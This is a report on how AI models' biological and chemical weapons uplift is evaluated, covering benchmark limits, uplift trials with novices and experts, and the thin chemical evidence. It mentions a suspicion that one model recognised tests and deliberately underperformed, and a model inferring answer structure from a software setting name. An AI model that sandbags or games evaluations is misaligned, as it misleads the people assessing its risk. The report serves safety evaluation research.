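Several parts of LAB-Bench are now close to saturation. For a safety argument, though, a test stops being useful once models outscore experts, which can happen well before they reach 100%. VCT can still be used to show that one model is better than another, but its results have not been reassuring since o3. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its four novice-level tests for similar reasons. These are TroubleshootingBench and a set of 60 multiple-choice questions, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting at five stages of making a biological threat.

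Refusals complicate the scores on that second test. GPT-6 Astra got 63% right, or 90% if refusals count as correct. In October 2026 OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a version that refuses less often, for approved biology organisations. It has the same weights (the numbers that training sets) as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). This version got 78% right, or 85% with its few refusals counted as correct, so the underlying model's ability on these questions is probably no higher than 85%. The experts' consensus score is 80%, so whether the model has outscored them depends on whether OpenAI counts four refused questions out of 60 as correct.

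A test can also lose its value if the answers leak. Published questions may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then recall answers it couldn't have worked out. OpenAI guards against this by keeping the Gryphon questions private and by using procedures in TroubleshootingBench that are not available online. Answers can also leak through the testing software. In one OpenAI test, the model had to pick which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. The model wasn't supposed to know that exactly one was correct each time, but some versions worked it out from the name of a setting in the software, which contained the words "single_true". A model that knew this could score 20% by guessing, when OpenAI's threshold for concern was only 30%, and OpenAI has retired the test.

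Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models are tested under different conditions. On 30 October OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's published World Class Bio score from 61.6% to 59.2%. Infobae reported that the model had been able to search the web during the original run, while the models it was compared with had not.

### The 2026 test suites

OpenAI and Anthropic have responded by adding tests whose answers come from unpublished laboratory measurements. The model has to predict each result because it can't find the answer online or remember it. OpenAI uses four such tests to check whether a model could help experts create new threats. The table gives GPT-6 Astra's best result on each test and the level that OpenAI provisionally treats as a warning sign.

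| What the model predicts | Result | Warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Whether altered shells of a harmless gene-therapy virus will assemble | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| How single changes affect the function of a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well certain bat coronaviruses enter cells of different mammals | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations will appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 12.6 | 9.4 |

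In each of these tests, OpenAI has replaced the dangerous problem with a safer and narrower one. The tests on the gene-therapy virus and the human protein are proxies for one part of biological design, choosing promising variants so that a laboratory has fewer to try. The coronavirus test is closer to the threat, but its measurements came from modified viruses that could not reproduce and involved no new mutations. The evolution test is a proxy for predicting how a virus changes under pressure from its host.

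In the human-protein test, the model sees measurements for about half of the mutations before predicting the rest. This makes the task easier than designing something from scratch, so OpenAI argues that a low score is reassuring. But as with the 2024 tests, a low score is reassuring only if a designer needs the skill being tested, here accurate prediction. Someone with a good laboratory might make up for poor predictions by testing more variants or using specialised software.

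Some evidence supports this doubt. GPT-6 Astra scored 0% on the retired protein-binding test. In November 2026 a laboratory tested proteins based on designs by its successor, GPT-6.2, and found signs of binding across five targets, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*. The two results are compatible because they come from different models and tasks, and specialised software helped choose which proteins to test. But a developer who took the 0% as a sign that such models were far from useful protein design would have been wrong within months.

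Anthropic's suite for Claude Opus 5 tests some of the same skills. Two long tasks test the planning needed to acquire a virus. The model scored 0.80 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic considers any score above 0.80 notable. In another test, the model gets a set of RNA sequences with unexplained scores. It has to predict the scores of further sequences and design new ones that would score well. Dyno Therapeutics, which built the test, had given it since 2018 to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. On average, Claude Opus 5 performed better than three quarters of them. This is one of the stronger human baselines in the field, because the people were specialists, had two to three hours, and were marked the same way as the model. Anthropic calls the skill "necessary but insufficient" for designing new biological sequences.

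Anthropic also ran an informal experiment that shows how much such tests can leave out. It gave models 24 hours and a budget of $10,000 to plan a project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle protein but not to a near-identical one. Claude Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Claude Opus 5 had done about as well as Mythos 5 on the automated tests, but one of its two attempts produced 17 unranked designs and the other produced none because the model got stuck checking its own work. Although there were only three runs and the Opus 5 version was an early one, two models with similar test scores differed greatly in their ability to finish a project. Anthropic used this evidence in judging Opus 5 the less dangerous of the two.

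OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra in November went further towards whole research tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes several:

- Bio-Probe contains 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a hypothesis, which stands in for helping a researcher decide what to try. With so few results, it can give only a rough estimate.
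- EUREKA-Bench tests whether the model can invent new methods of prediction in computational biology. It stands in for scientific creativity, and graders mark novelty separately from accuracy.
- An outside tester, Sequitur Research, had the model carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work on three harmless organisms without help. The model had to plan the work, operate instruments and recover from mistakes.

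The laboratory simulation comes closest to testing a chain of stages. However, it assumes an advanced, well-equipped facility that a model can operate, so it provides little evidence about a novice working by hand at a bench. It also contains only the failures its designers anticipated. OpenAI has not yet decided what result would be worrying.

The test results for GPT-6.2 Astra are also inconsistent. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on OpenAI's own novice-level tests, while Sequitur found large improvements and SecureBio found mixed results. Two experts in pandemic science tried to get ideas for new threats from an unrestricted version and judged it weak at this. thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, suspects that the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed. That is possible, but the results could also differ because the tests measure different skills. A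 model can improve at long laboratory projects without improving at multiple-choice questions.

### Whether high scores overstate the danger

Ho and Berg conclude that a model that does badly on the older tests probably adds little risk. They find it unclear what a good score implies, because it is uncertain how much the tested skill contributes to making a weapon.

Sceptics think it contributes little. Some tacit knowledge, such as the feel for handling delicate cells, comes only from physical practice, and no written question can test it. An attacker also needs a laboratory, which is expensive to equip and hard to set up unnoticed. Chan and colleagues also caution that a high VCT score does not establish the ability to complete an experiment from start to finish. On this view, the models have improved at the 0.8 stages in the chain but barely at the 0.2 stage.

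Chan and colleagues cite an analysis which found that current models could accurately guide someone through a hazardous virology procedure. Ho and Berg add that not all tacit knowledge is physical, so high scores on written tests of it still count as some evidence. They also note that people more worried about the risk could reply that quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. Tests of single stages can also miss gains that build up. If a model raised the chance of success at each of five stages from 50% to 60%, no single test would show a dramatic change, but the overall chance would be about two and a half times as high. Anthropic also worries that short tests miss the general boost that a capable model gives to biological research, which even experienced scientists find hard to draw out.

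Some direct evidence also suggests that a good result on a computer can carry over to the laboratory. One of SecureBio's tests requires a model to write instructions for a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues report that a real robot assembled the intended DNA in all three experiments when researchers ran instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini-high on it. That result covers only one step, which was automated and so did not require the manual skill that a novice lacks.

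Which side is right probably depends on who is using the model. Written tests don't measure manual skill, which beginners lack, so a high score probably overstates how much the model would help them. A trained biologist with a laboratory has that skill and may lack only the specialist knowledge in which models now beat experts, so the same score could understate the danger. SecureBio's scientists found that an unrestricted GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human judgement.

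## Trials of what novices can do with a model's help

Written tests don't measure how much a person would gain from using a model. Researchers measure that gain, called uplift, with trials in which two groups of people do the same task and only one group has a model.

### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first choose which threat actor to study. They recruit people with little or no laboratory experience to represent lone amateurs, but would need specialists to represent a well-funded weapons programme. They then pick a harmless task that requires the skills this actor would need.

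These trials randomly assign participants to work with or without the model. This makes the two groups likely to be similar in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the model. The control group can use the internet because a real attacker could too. Researchers often use a model without safeguards to avoid the refusals that complicated RAND's 2024 trial.

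The people who score the results should not know which participants had access to a model, in case their expectations affect the marks. The participants themselves will know, and those without a model may give up sooner because of it. Careful researchers also register their main outcome in advance, so that they can't pick the most striking comparison afterwards.

Uplift can be a ratio or a difference. If p₁ is the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it, then

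ratio = p₁ / p₀ and difference = p₁ − p₀.

A rise in the success rate from 1% to 4% and a rise from 20% to 80% both give a ratio of 4, but the differences are 3 and 60 percentage points. The control group's success rate also limits how high the ratio can go. If 60% of the control group succeed, the ratio cannot exceed 1.67, however good the model is.

The choice of task can determine whether a trial shows any benefit from a model. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI, because otherwise a model has little room to help. But on a task so hard that almost everyone fails, even a helpful model may add only one or two successes. Dividing the task into parts eases both problems, since researchers can then see how far each person got. Romero-Severson and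 colleagues would let participants attempt each part even if they had failed the one before.

### Beginners at a computer

Two studies published in February 2026 gave beginners much the same models and got very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, found a large gain from model access. It used problems from eight test sets, including the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and LAB-Bench, and allowed participants up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Participants with model access could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

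Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had taken four of the same tests using the internet, and novices with models beat them on three. The models still had their safeguards, but 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the sensitive information they needed.

Only part of the study was a randomised trial. The researchers randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to work with or without models on long tasks that involved programming. Ten others, from fields such as English and philosophy, answered the written questions and alternated between the two conditions from one task to the next. Alternating lets each person serve as their own comparison, but ten people are a small sample of beginners. Most of those doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage with no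 bonus for right answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this gave participants little reason to cheat, but it also gave those stuck without a model little reason to persevere, which could have inflated the ratio.

A large gain on tests like these is unsurprising. On VCT, a beginner who simply copied o3's answers would outscore most expert virologists. More surprisingly, the models working alone often did better than the beginners using them. The beginners must sometimes have asked poor questions or rejected good answers. On one long virology task the conditions even favoured the people, because they received the key scientific paper while the models did not, and the models scored zero whenever they refused.

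### Beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. The research nonprofit Active Site ran the trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques.

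The participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks together simulated making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The laboratory contained everything they needed, but they received only a goal for each task. They had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

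All participants had four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had access to the internet with AI tools blocked. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them across the groups so that the scientists assessing them could not tell whose they were.

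The main outcome, registered in advance, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models succeeded at all three, compared with five people without them. Active Site also published the success rate for each task.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring out liquids accurately | 78% | 82% |
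| Growing human cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The comparison of the core tasks had only nine successes in total, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The other results lean towards a small benefit from using models. The gap was widest for growing cells, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in the models' favour about 6% of the time. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner.

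Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with models than without had completed every step except the last one in assembling DNA. Nobody can reach a later step without passing the earlier ones, so a group that starts well will tend to stay ahead, which makes this result less decisive than it seems. In an analysis devised after seeing the data, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

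The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what beginners could do in the laboratory, and weaker evidence that they helped a little. Most specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted more help. More participants managed both to assemble DNA and to produce the virus than the 2% or 3% expected if the two skills were unrelated. Some beginners were probably good at laboratory work in general, and an average over the whole group reveals little about how much a model would help them.

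An attacker's task would be harder than the participants' in some ways and easier in others. The participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, and the DNA work was simpler than it usually is. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another person for help. The completion rates of 5% and 7% are therefore a poor guide to how often a real attempt would succeed. Comparing the two groups is more useful, because both worked under the same conditions.

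### Why the models helped so little

The two studies used models of the same generation, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the contrast between them must come mainly from the tasks and the way people used the models. It may have arisen because beginners lack hands-on skill that text cannot convey, because the models gave them bad advice, or because the beginners failed to draw out the good advice the models could give.

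The participants' opinions support the explanation based on hands-on skill. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. A video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep a dish sterile better than a written answer can. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

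The success rates fit this explanation less well. Specialists had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends on touch and judgement that people usually learn from a mentor, but more than half of the group without models managed it. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a similar result from a 2024 laboratory pilot in which eight people attempted basic procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, and everyone did surprisingly well.

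The pilot by Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory supports the same conclusion. They asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, which takes about three days. Five had OpenAI's o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three people with o1 finished, compared with one person without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Chemical analysis confirmed the product for three of those four and two of those three.

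These numbers are too small to show an effect of the model. A lead as large as the one on the first attempt would occur by chance about one time in four. Experts also helped whenever a participant got stuck, which would tend to narrow the gap because the people without a model had someone else to ask. Both pilots still suggest that beginners can learn simple bench work quickly, but this may not hold for harder procedures, at which most people in the Active Site trial failed.

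In November 2026 researchers at SecureBio and RAND published evidence that the models had given bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of participants who had used models, concentrating on DNA assembly, the one task on which that group had done worse. Before starting the physical work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a method for joining them. These choices can be made on a computer and require no manual skill, so a good model should be able to help.

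Under the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with models had requested materials and 56 of those had requested the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA. The other 44 appeared to have had a sound plan and failed at the bench, which looked like strong evidence that manual skill, not planning, was the barrier.

But many participants had requested several pieces, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues checked what people had used in their last attempt and found that 27 had combined the wrong pieces and another four had chosen the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plan could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

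The success rate at the bench for all beginners is probably lower than 41%, because people who planned well may also have been more careful in their lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues present the figure as an upper estimate for this reason. But if all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have made the correct DNA. That is 32%, well above the 18% in the group without models, so better advice alone might have produced a visible effect on this task.

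Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 avoid several of the consequential mistakes that the 2025 models made, including recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method. The newer models also cope much better with badly written prompts. Another trial would be needed to show that novices can act on this better advice. Still, the improvement weakens any argument that the 2025 result shows a lasting limit on what models can do for novices.

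The third explanation, poor prompting, overlaps with bad advice, because a vague question often gets a wrong answer. Two in five participants with models never uploaded a photograph, even though the models could have examined pictures of their cells or equipment. Hong and colleagues add that benchmark questions come from experts who know the technical terms, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues found that models often did better alone, which also suggests that people were getting less out of them than they could.

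One result in the laboratory trial seems to contradict this. People who used the models more heavily or uploaded more pictures were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. However, people who are struggling tend to ask for more help, which could hide a real benefit. A better test would give randomly chosen participants thorough training in using the models, or a skilled operator to work beside them.

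The evidence does not show exactly how much each cause contributed, but a lack of manual skill alone no longer explains the result well. At least 31 of the 77 people with models started lab work without a workable plan for assembling DNA, and another 17 never requested materials. This distinction matters for predictions because better models will do little for people with poor manual skills but can prevent planning errors. Newer models already avoid some of those errors, and models that are more tolerant of bad prompts also make up for some poor prompting.

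### Anthropic's planning trials

Few developers have run trials of this kind on their own models. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven companies that July and listed a trial only for Anthropic. OpenAI's trial with GPT-4 was a year and a half old by then.

Anthropic used a trial to help decide how to release Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and specialists at the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. The group with only the internet averaged 25%. Two other groups used models without safeguards. The group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with the stronger Opus 4 averaged 63%, which was 2.53 times the internet-only average. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

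Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would increase it significantly. The result was below 2.8, but the company considered it too close to rule out that the model could seriously help novices, so it released the model with stronger safeguards. That caution was justified, because the ratio would have been 2.86 if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and a different group of ten people could easily have scored three points lower.

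No model could have reached the upper figure, a ratio of 5, in this trial because a perfect plan would have scored only four times the control group's average. Anthropic's alternative, a gain of 80 percentage points, was also impossible because the control group averaged 25%, which left only 75 points to gain.

RAND's 2024 trial found no benefit from models on a similar planning task. Anthropic attributes the change to better models, which probably explain much of it. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards and RAND did not, so the difference between the two results does not measure progress in models alone.

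A later trial used people with more training. For the Claude Mythos Preview system card of April 2026, Anthropic asked biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons or defence to write a full laboratory procedure for producing a difficult virus. They had 16 hours. Graders checked each procedure for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the attempt.

Twelve people with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, and ten with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The Mythos group also did significantly better than six people with only the internet. The best procedure still had two critical failures, and the company had set an average below 1.8 as its threshold for a notable result. Comparisons between these small groups are unreliable. An earlier group with Opus 4.5, the predecessor of Opus 4.6, averaged 5.6 and so did better than the Opus 4.6 group,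 though it had four days instead of three to fit in its 16 hours.

The practical benefit of a fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is hard to judge. Neither procedure would work as written, so the benefit depends on whether the user can find and fix the remaining errors. In a September 2026 system card, Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its mistakes, while others carried them forward. The same improvement in a written procedure may therefore help a trained biologist much more than a beginner.

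Mythos Preview alone averaged 4.0 critical failures over five runs, slightly fewer than the biologists who used it. The Scale AI and SecureBio study found the same pattern, but the participants here had years of training. If the pattern holds up, the model's score alone may be a better guide to performance on such written tasks than a trial with a dozen people, and far cheaper to obtain.

Some later exercises have relied more on what participants reported. In tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had five teams of three non-experts develop scenarios for a catastrophic attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but every plan had critical gaps. Such reports are weak evidence. The Active Site participants, for example, lost confidence in the models after several weeks of trying to use them for real work.

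### Cost, speed and the lack of expert trials

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. In a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, argues that this is less prohibitive than it sounds. By his figures, LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million and VCT about $0.4 million, and models often outscore experts on such tests within months. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and letting participants use one more model is easy, but measuring that model separately would require another group of people.

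Staffing was the bigger obstacle. Four people spent more than a year designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval, recruiting participants and running the trial. Companies usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. Four new frontier models appeared while the trial was running. Participants got access to GPT-5 on day 28 of 39, and the results came out six months after the last session. The Los Alamos pilot was much smaller, but its report on o1 still appeared a year after OpenAI released the full model.

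In the post for METR, Righetti proposes running trials on a separate schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. Romero-Severson and colleagues similarly want a few large trials to identify the steps at which models help, so that researchers can build automated tests of those steps. Running trials on a separate schedule would work only if a company can still tighten its safeguards when a worrying result arrives, which may be six months after release. It can't do that once it has published the model's weights for anyone to download.

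Anthropic may skip novice trials for a model that does not advance the frontier, because it considers the result unlikely to change its risk assessment. This saves effort for the models that matter most. But if the company uses automated tests to decide which models those are, it is relying on the same tests that a trial is supposed to check.

Romero-Severson and colleagues doubt that trials should aim for large numbers of participants. They think people and circumstances vary too much for a formal significance test to make sense, and recommend observing in detail how people use a model. In their own pilot, an early version of ChatGPT with video and voice repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none, an error that a success rate would not have revealed. The November reanalysis also depended on transcripts and notebooks. But observing ten people could not have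 ruled out a large average effect, which the Active Site trial came close to doing. The best trials will need both large numbers and detailed observation. Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models and users change.

All three of these laboratory trials recruited beginners. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, an essay responding to the Active Site result, argues that this is the wrong group to watch, because experts are closer to being able to cause a catastrophe and a model could make them capable of one first. This is persuasive for new or modified agents, which a beginner could hardly attempt. Beginners still matter because there are so many more of them that a modest gain in their abilities could also be dangerous.

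Trials with experts are harder to run because specialists are expensive and few, and the research that would test them properly may be hazardous. Success is also difficult to define when the task is to invent something, whereas a trial with beginners can check whether they made the correct DNA. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, because the methods will take several rounds to get right.

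As a partial substitute, Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled in using models and asked each pair to use Claude Mythos 5 to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, which suggested that the model had made up for the missing expertise. Graders estimated that the work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model.

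With six teams, non-specialists would take the top two places by chance one time in five. Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1, using two specialist and three non-specialist teams. The specialists did slightly better, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Every team in both exercises had a model, so the graders could only guess how much time it saved. The exercises do test what a biologist can achieve with a skilled operator, which the trials with novices did not. Adding a control group of similar pairs without a model would let the exercises measure uplift, though only for work done on paper.

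## Why chemical hazards are measured least

All the uplift trials described so far concerned biology, as most do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies with human participants, nine of which dealt only or mainly with biology. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial in which 30 experts covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics together, found no significant uplift.

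### How little developers report

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat chemical and biological weapons as a single category. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "High" in that category, but all ten of the tests it listed were about biology. It explained that biological threats could be more severe, so it prioritizes biology tests and uses them as indicators for the whole category. The same mismatch had appeared by July 2025, when OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card gave that product the same joint rating but described the threshold as helping a novice to create severe biological harm.

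Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November, gives results for ten biological tests and exercises, but its section on chemical risks is two sentences long. Anthropic says there that it ran no chemical evaluations of its own, monitored for chemical misuse, and relied on partners to assess chemical weapons risks. Some testing may therefore have been done but not made public.

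By September 2026, slightly more evidence was available. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Mythos 5.1, three chemistry experts tried to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third gave it 0, which means it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. Three ratings are too few to tell whether the third expert found a real weakness, chose a harder problem or used the model badly.

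All of Anthropic's automated weapons-related tests for Mythos 5.1 were biological. The model did well on an organic chemistry benchmark, but Anthropic reports that result under general scientific abilities, not in the hazard assessment. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covers both chemistry and biology, but when the company explains why Mythos 5.1 falls short of it, it refers to the research needed for novel biological weapons. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside critique, agrees that the model probably falls short but objects that only three people assessed the chemical side.

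A few developers also run the chemistry questions from the WMDP benchmark, but those test only knowledge.

### Why biology results do not carry over

What an attacker needs for a chemical weapon differs in several ways from what they need for a biological one, so even a good biology score may not be informative about chemistry.

Biological and chemical work require different skills. Biological work depends on keeping living material alive and uncontaminated, and a beginner may not know for days that something has gone wrong. Knowing why a cell culture died is not much help with chemical work, which requires controlling reactions, purifying the product and handling substances that can injure the person making them.

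Quantity also matters more in chemistry than in biology. A contagious agent spreads on its own. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round. A chemical does not reproduce, so an attacker who wants to harm more people generally has to make and deliver more of it. Large-scale production can therefore be a major obstacle for a chemical weapon, while it may be a minor one for some biological agents.

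The controls on biological and chemical hazards also differ. Many companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for dangerous sequences. For chemicals, the main international control is the Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty under which governments declare certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients and accept inspections by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Testing whether a model can get past DNA screening therefore doesn't measure whether it could help someone get around chemical controls.

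### The threshold-exceedance study

Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights provide the most detailed public evidence on chemistry. In their study, reported in July 2026, 527 people with little expertise wrote attack plans in one of four areas: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. The study tested an unreleased frontier model, which participants knew only by a false name.

Participants in the chemical part had completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject but had no degree in one. Each played a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event. The researchers specified the agent and the target, and participants planned the remaining stages, from acquiring materials to avoiding detection. Nobody carried out any part of a plan.

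There were three groups:

- The control group, 47 people in the chemical part, spent a six-hour day writing a plan with an ordinary search engine.
- The treatment group, 45 people, spent the same time writing a plan with the model.
- The crossover group, another 45 people, wrote a plan without the model on the first day and spent four hours improving it with the model on the second.

This design separates two kinds of help. "Generative" uplift is the benefit of having the model while writing a plan from scratch, so the researchers compared the treatment group with all 92 people who worked without it on the first day. "Revisionist" uplift is the benefit of using the model to improve an existing plan, so they compared the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans. The distinction is useful because a model might be poor at devising a plan but good at finding flaws in someone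 else's. In at least one of the four areas, the two measures moved significantly in opposite directions.

At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. The technical experts judged whether the science was accurate and complete and how likely each stage was to succeed. The operational experts, with backgrounds in fields such as terrorism research, intelligence and policing, judged whether the attacker could manage the practical side and avoid being caught. If two graders disagreed widely, another expert joined them.

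Gupta and colleagues set a demanding rule for "material uplift". On at least one measure, the generative and revisionist improvements both had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both also had to be at least 10% of the measure's range, or about one point on an 11-point scale.

The chemical plans did not meet this rule. The experts found no improvement in the science, but operational scores rose when people revised their plans with the model, and the increase came close to the threshold. Only the radiological plans showed material uplift. Amazon responded with further safety training and updated filters, and the results of a repeat test no longer exceeded the thresholds.

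The table also includes two of the study's secondary criteria. For the first, experts judged how often the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate. For the second, they estimated the chance that a plan made with the model would succeed in delivering the weapon (or, in the nuclear case, the stolen material). The researchers compared that estimate with the share of real plots or thefts that had reached that stage.

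| Area | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction | Estimated chance of delivery | Past rate used as threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The same model, tested in the same way, gave expert-level instruction far more often in chemistry (69%) than in biology (19%). This gap is a reason to doubt that biology tests can stand in for chemical ones. Different experts graded the two areas, so some of the gap may reflect stricter grading in biology. Gupta and colleagues conclude that testers must evaluate each area separately.

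### How much one study can bear

This study is large for the field and the grading was blind, so it is fair evidence that this model did not greatly improve the science in beginners' written plans. But a comparison of 45 plans with 92 can reliably detect only a difference of at least about half a standard deviation, and the correction for multiple comparisons raises that minimum, so a smaller benefit could have gone undetected.

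The near-miss on operational skill is much harder to interpret, because no group revised its plans without the model. People who spend four more hours on a plan will probably improve it even without a model. The operational experts gave the revised chemical plans a 28% chance of delivery, compared with 17% for plans written with the model in one day. Both groups had used the model, so the extra time may explain the difference. Starting with one's own ideas and then consulting the model might also work better than relying on it from the start. The biological and radiological plans show a similar pattern. A fourth group, revising with only a search engine, would have largely settled whether the model or the extra time improved the plans.

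The decision rule also makes false reassurance more likely. A model that was excellent at improving plans but no help in starting them could never show "material uplift", even though a real attacker could start a plan alone and consult the model later.

The thresholds based on past plots, which come from a database of attempts by non-state groups and individuals, are even stranger. Because 55% of past chemical plotters went on to use their weapon, a model's users had to reach 55% to raise concern, whereas radiological plans needed only 7%. The threshold is therefore highest for the weapons that past plotters most often went on to use. The chemical plans reached an estimated 11%, which would have exceeded the radiological threshold. The criterion also covers only plans made with the model, so it cannot show whether the model made any difference.

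The estimated chances are also not reliable as literal probabilities. The technical experts gave the chemical plans an 11% chance of delivering the weapon and the same chance of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every release would harm at least 100 people. In the database, about 5% of actual chemical attacks harmed that many. The study's scenario involved a crowded event, which would raise the figure, but probably not to nearly 100%.

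Some details of the method are unclear. Gupta and colleagues call the study a randomised trial, but they describe trying to balance the groups by experience with language models. They do not report removing the model's refusals, and refusals could have hidden some of its ability. They also excluded trained chemists, reasoning that they could already plan an attack. That is reasonable for a study of novices, but it means the study does not show how much a model would help someone who knows the chemistry but lacks, for example, the operational skill.

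One study with these limits can show that chemical uplift is measurable, but it is not enough to conclude that frontier models in general give little help with chemical weapons. It is especially weak evidence about later models and laboratory work.

### What a sound chemical assessment would need

Chemical testing needs its own threat models, based on where chemical attackers tend to fail. Chemistry offers more history to learn from than biology does. The database Gupta and colleagues used contains 387 chemical plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, and in 173 of them the agent was never used. Finding out what stopped those 173 would help testers decide which skills to measure. If most of the plotters were caught early, for example, a test of laboratory knowledge would miss the main obstacle.

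The tests also need expert baselines: trained chemists should do the same tasks as the model under the same conditions, as virologists did for the Virology Capabilities Test. Three experts rating their own sessions with a model cannot provide such a baseline.

Safe laboratory stand-ins for dangerous compounds should be feasible. Volunteers could try to make a harmless compound that requires similar general skills, with and without a model, much as Active Site's volunteers tried to produce a harmless virus. Researchers could then use instruments to measure how much they made and how pure it was, which would leave less to graders' judgement. It is difficult to choose a compound that is hard to make for the same reasons as the dangerous one, and to demonstrate this without publishing a guide to making the dangerous one.

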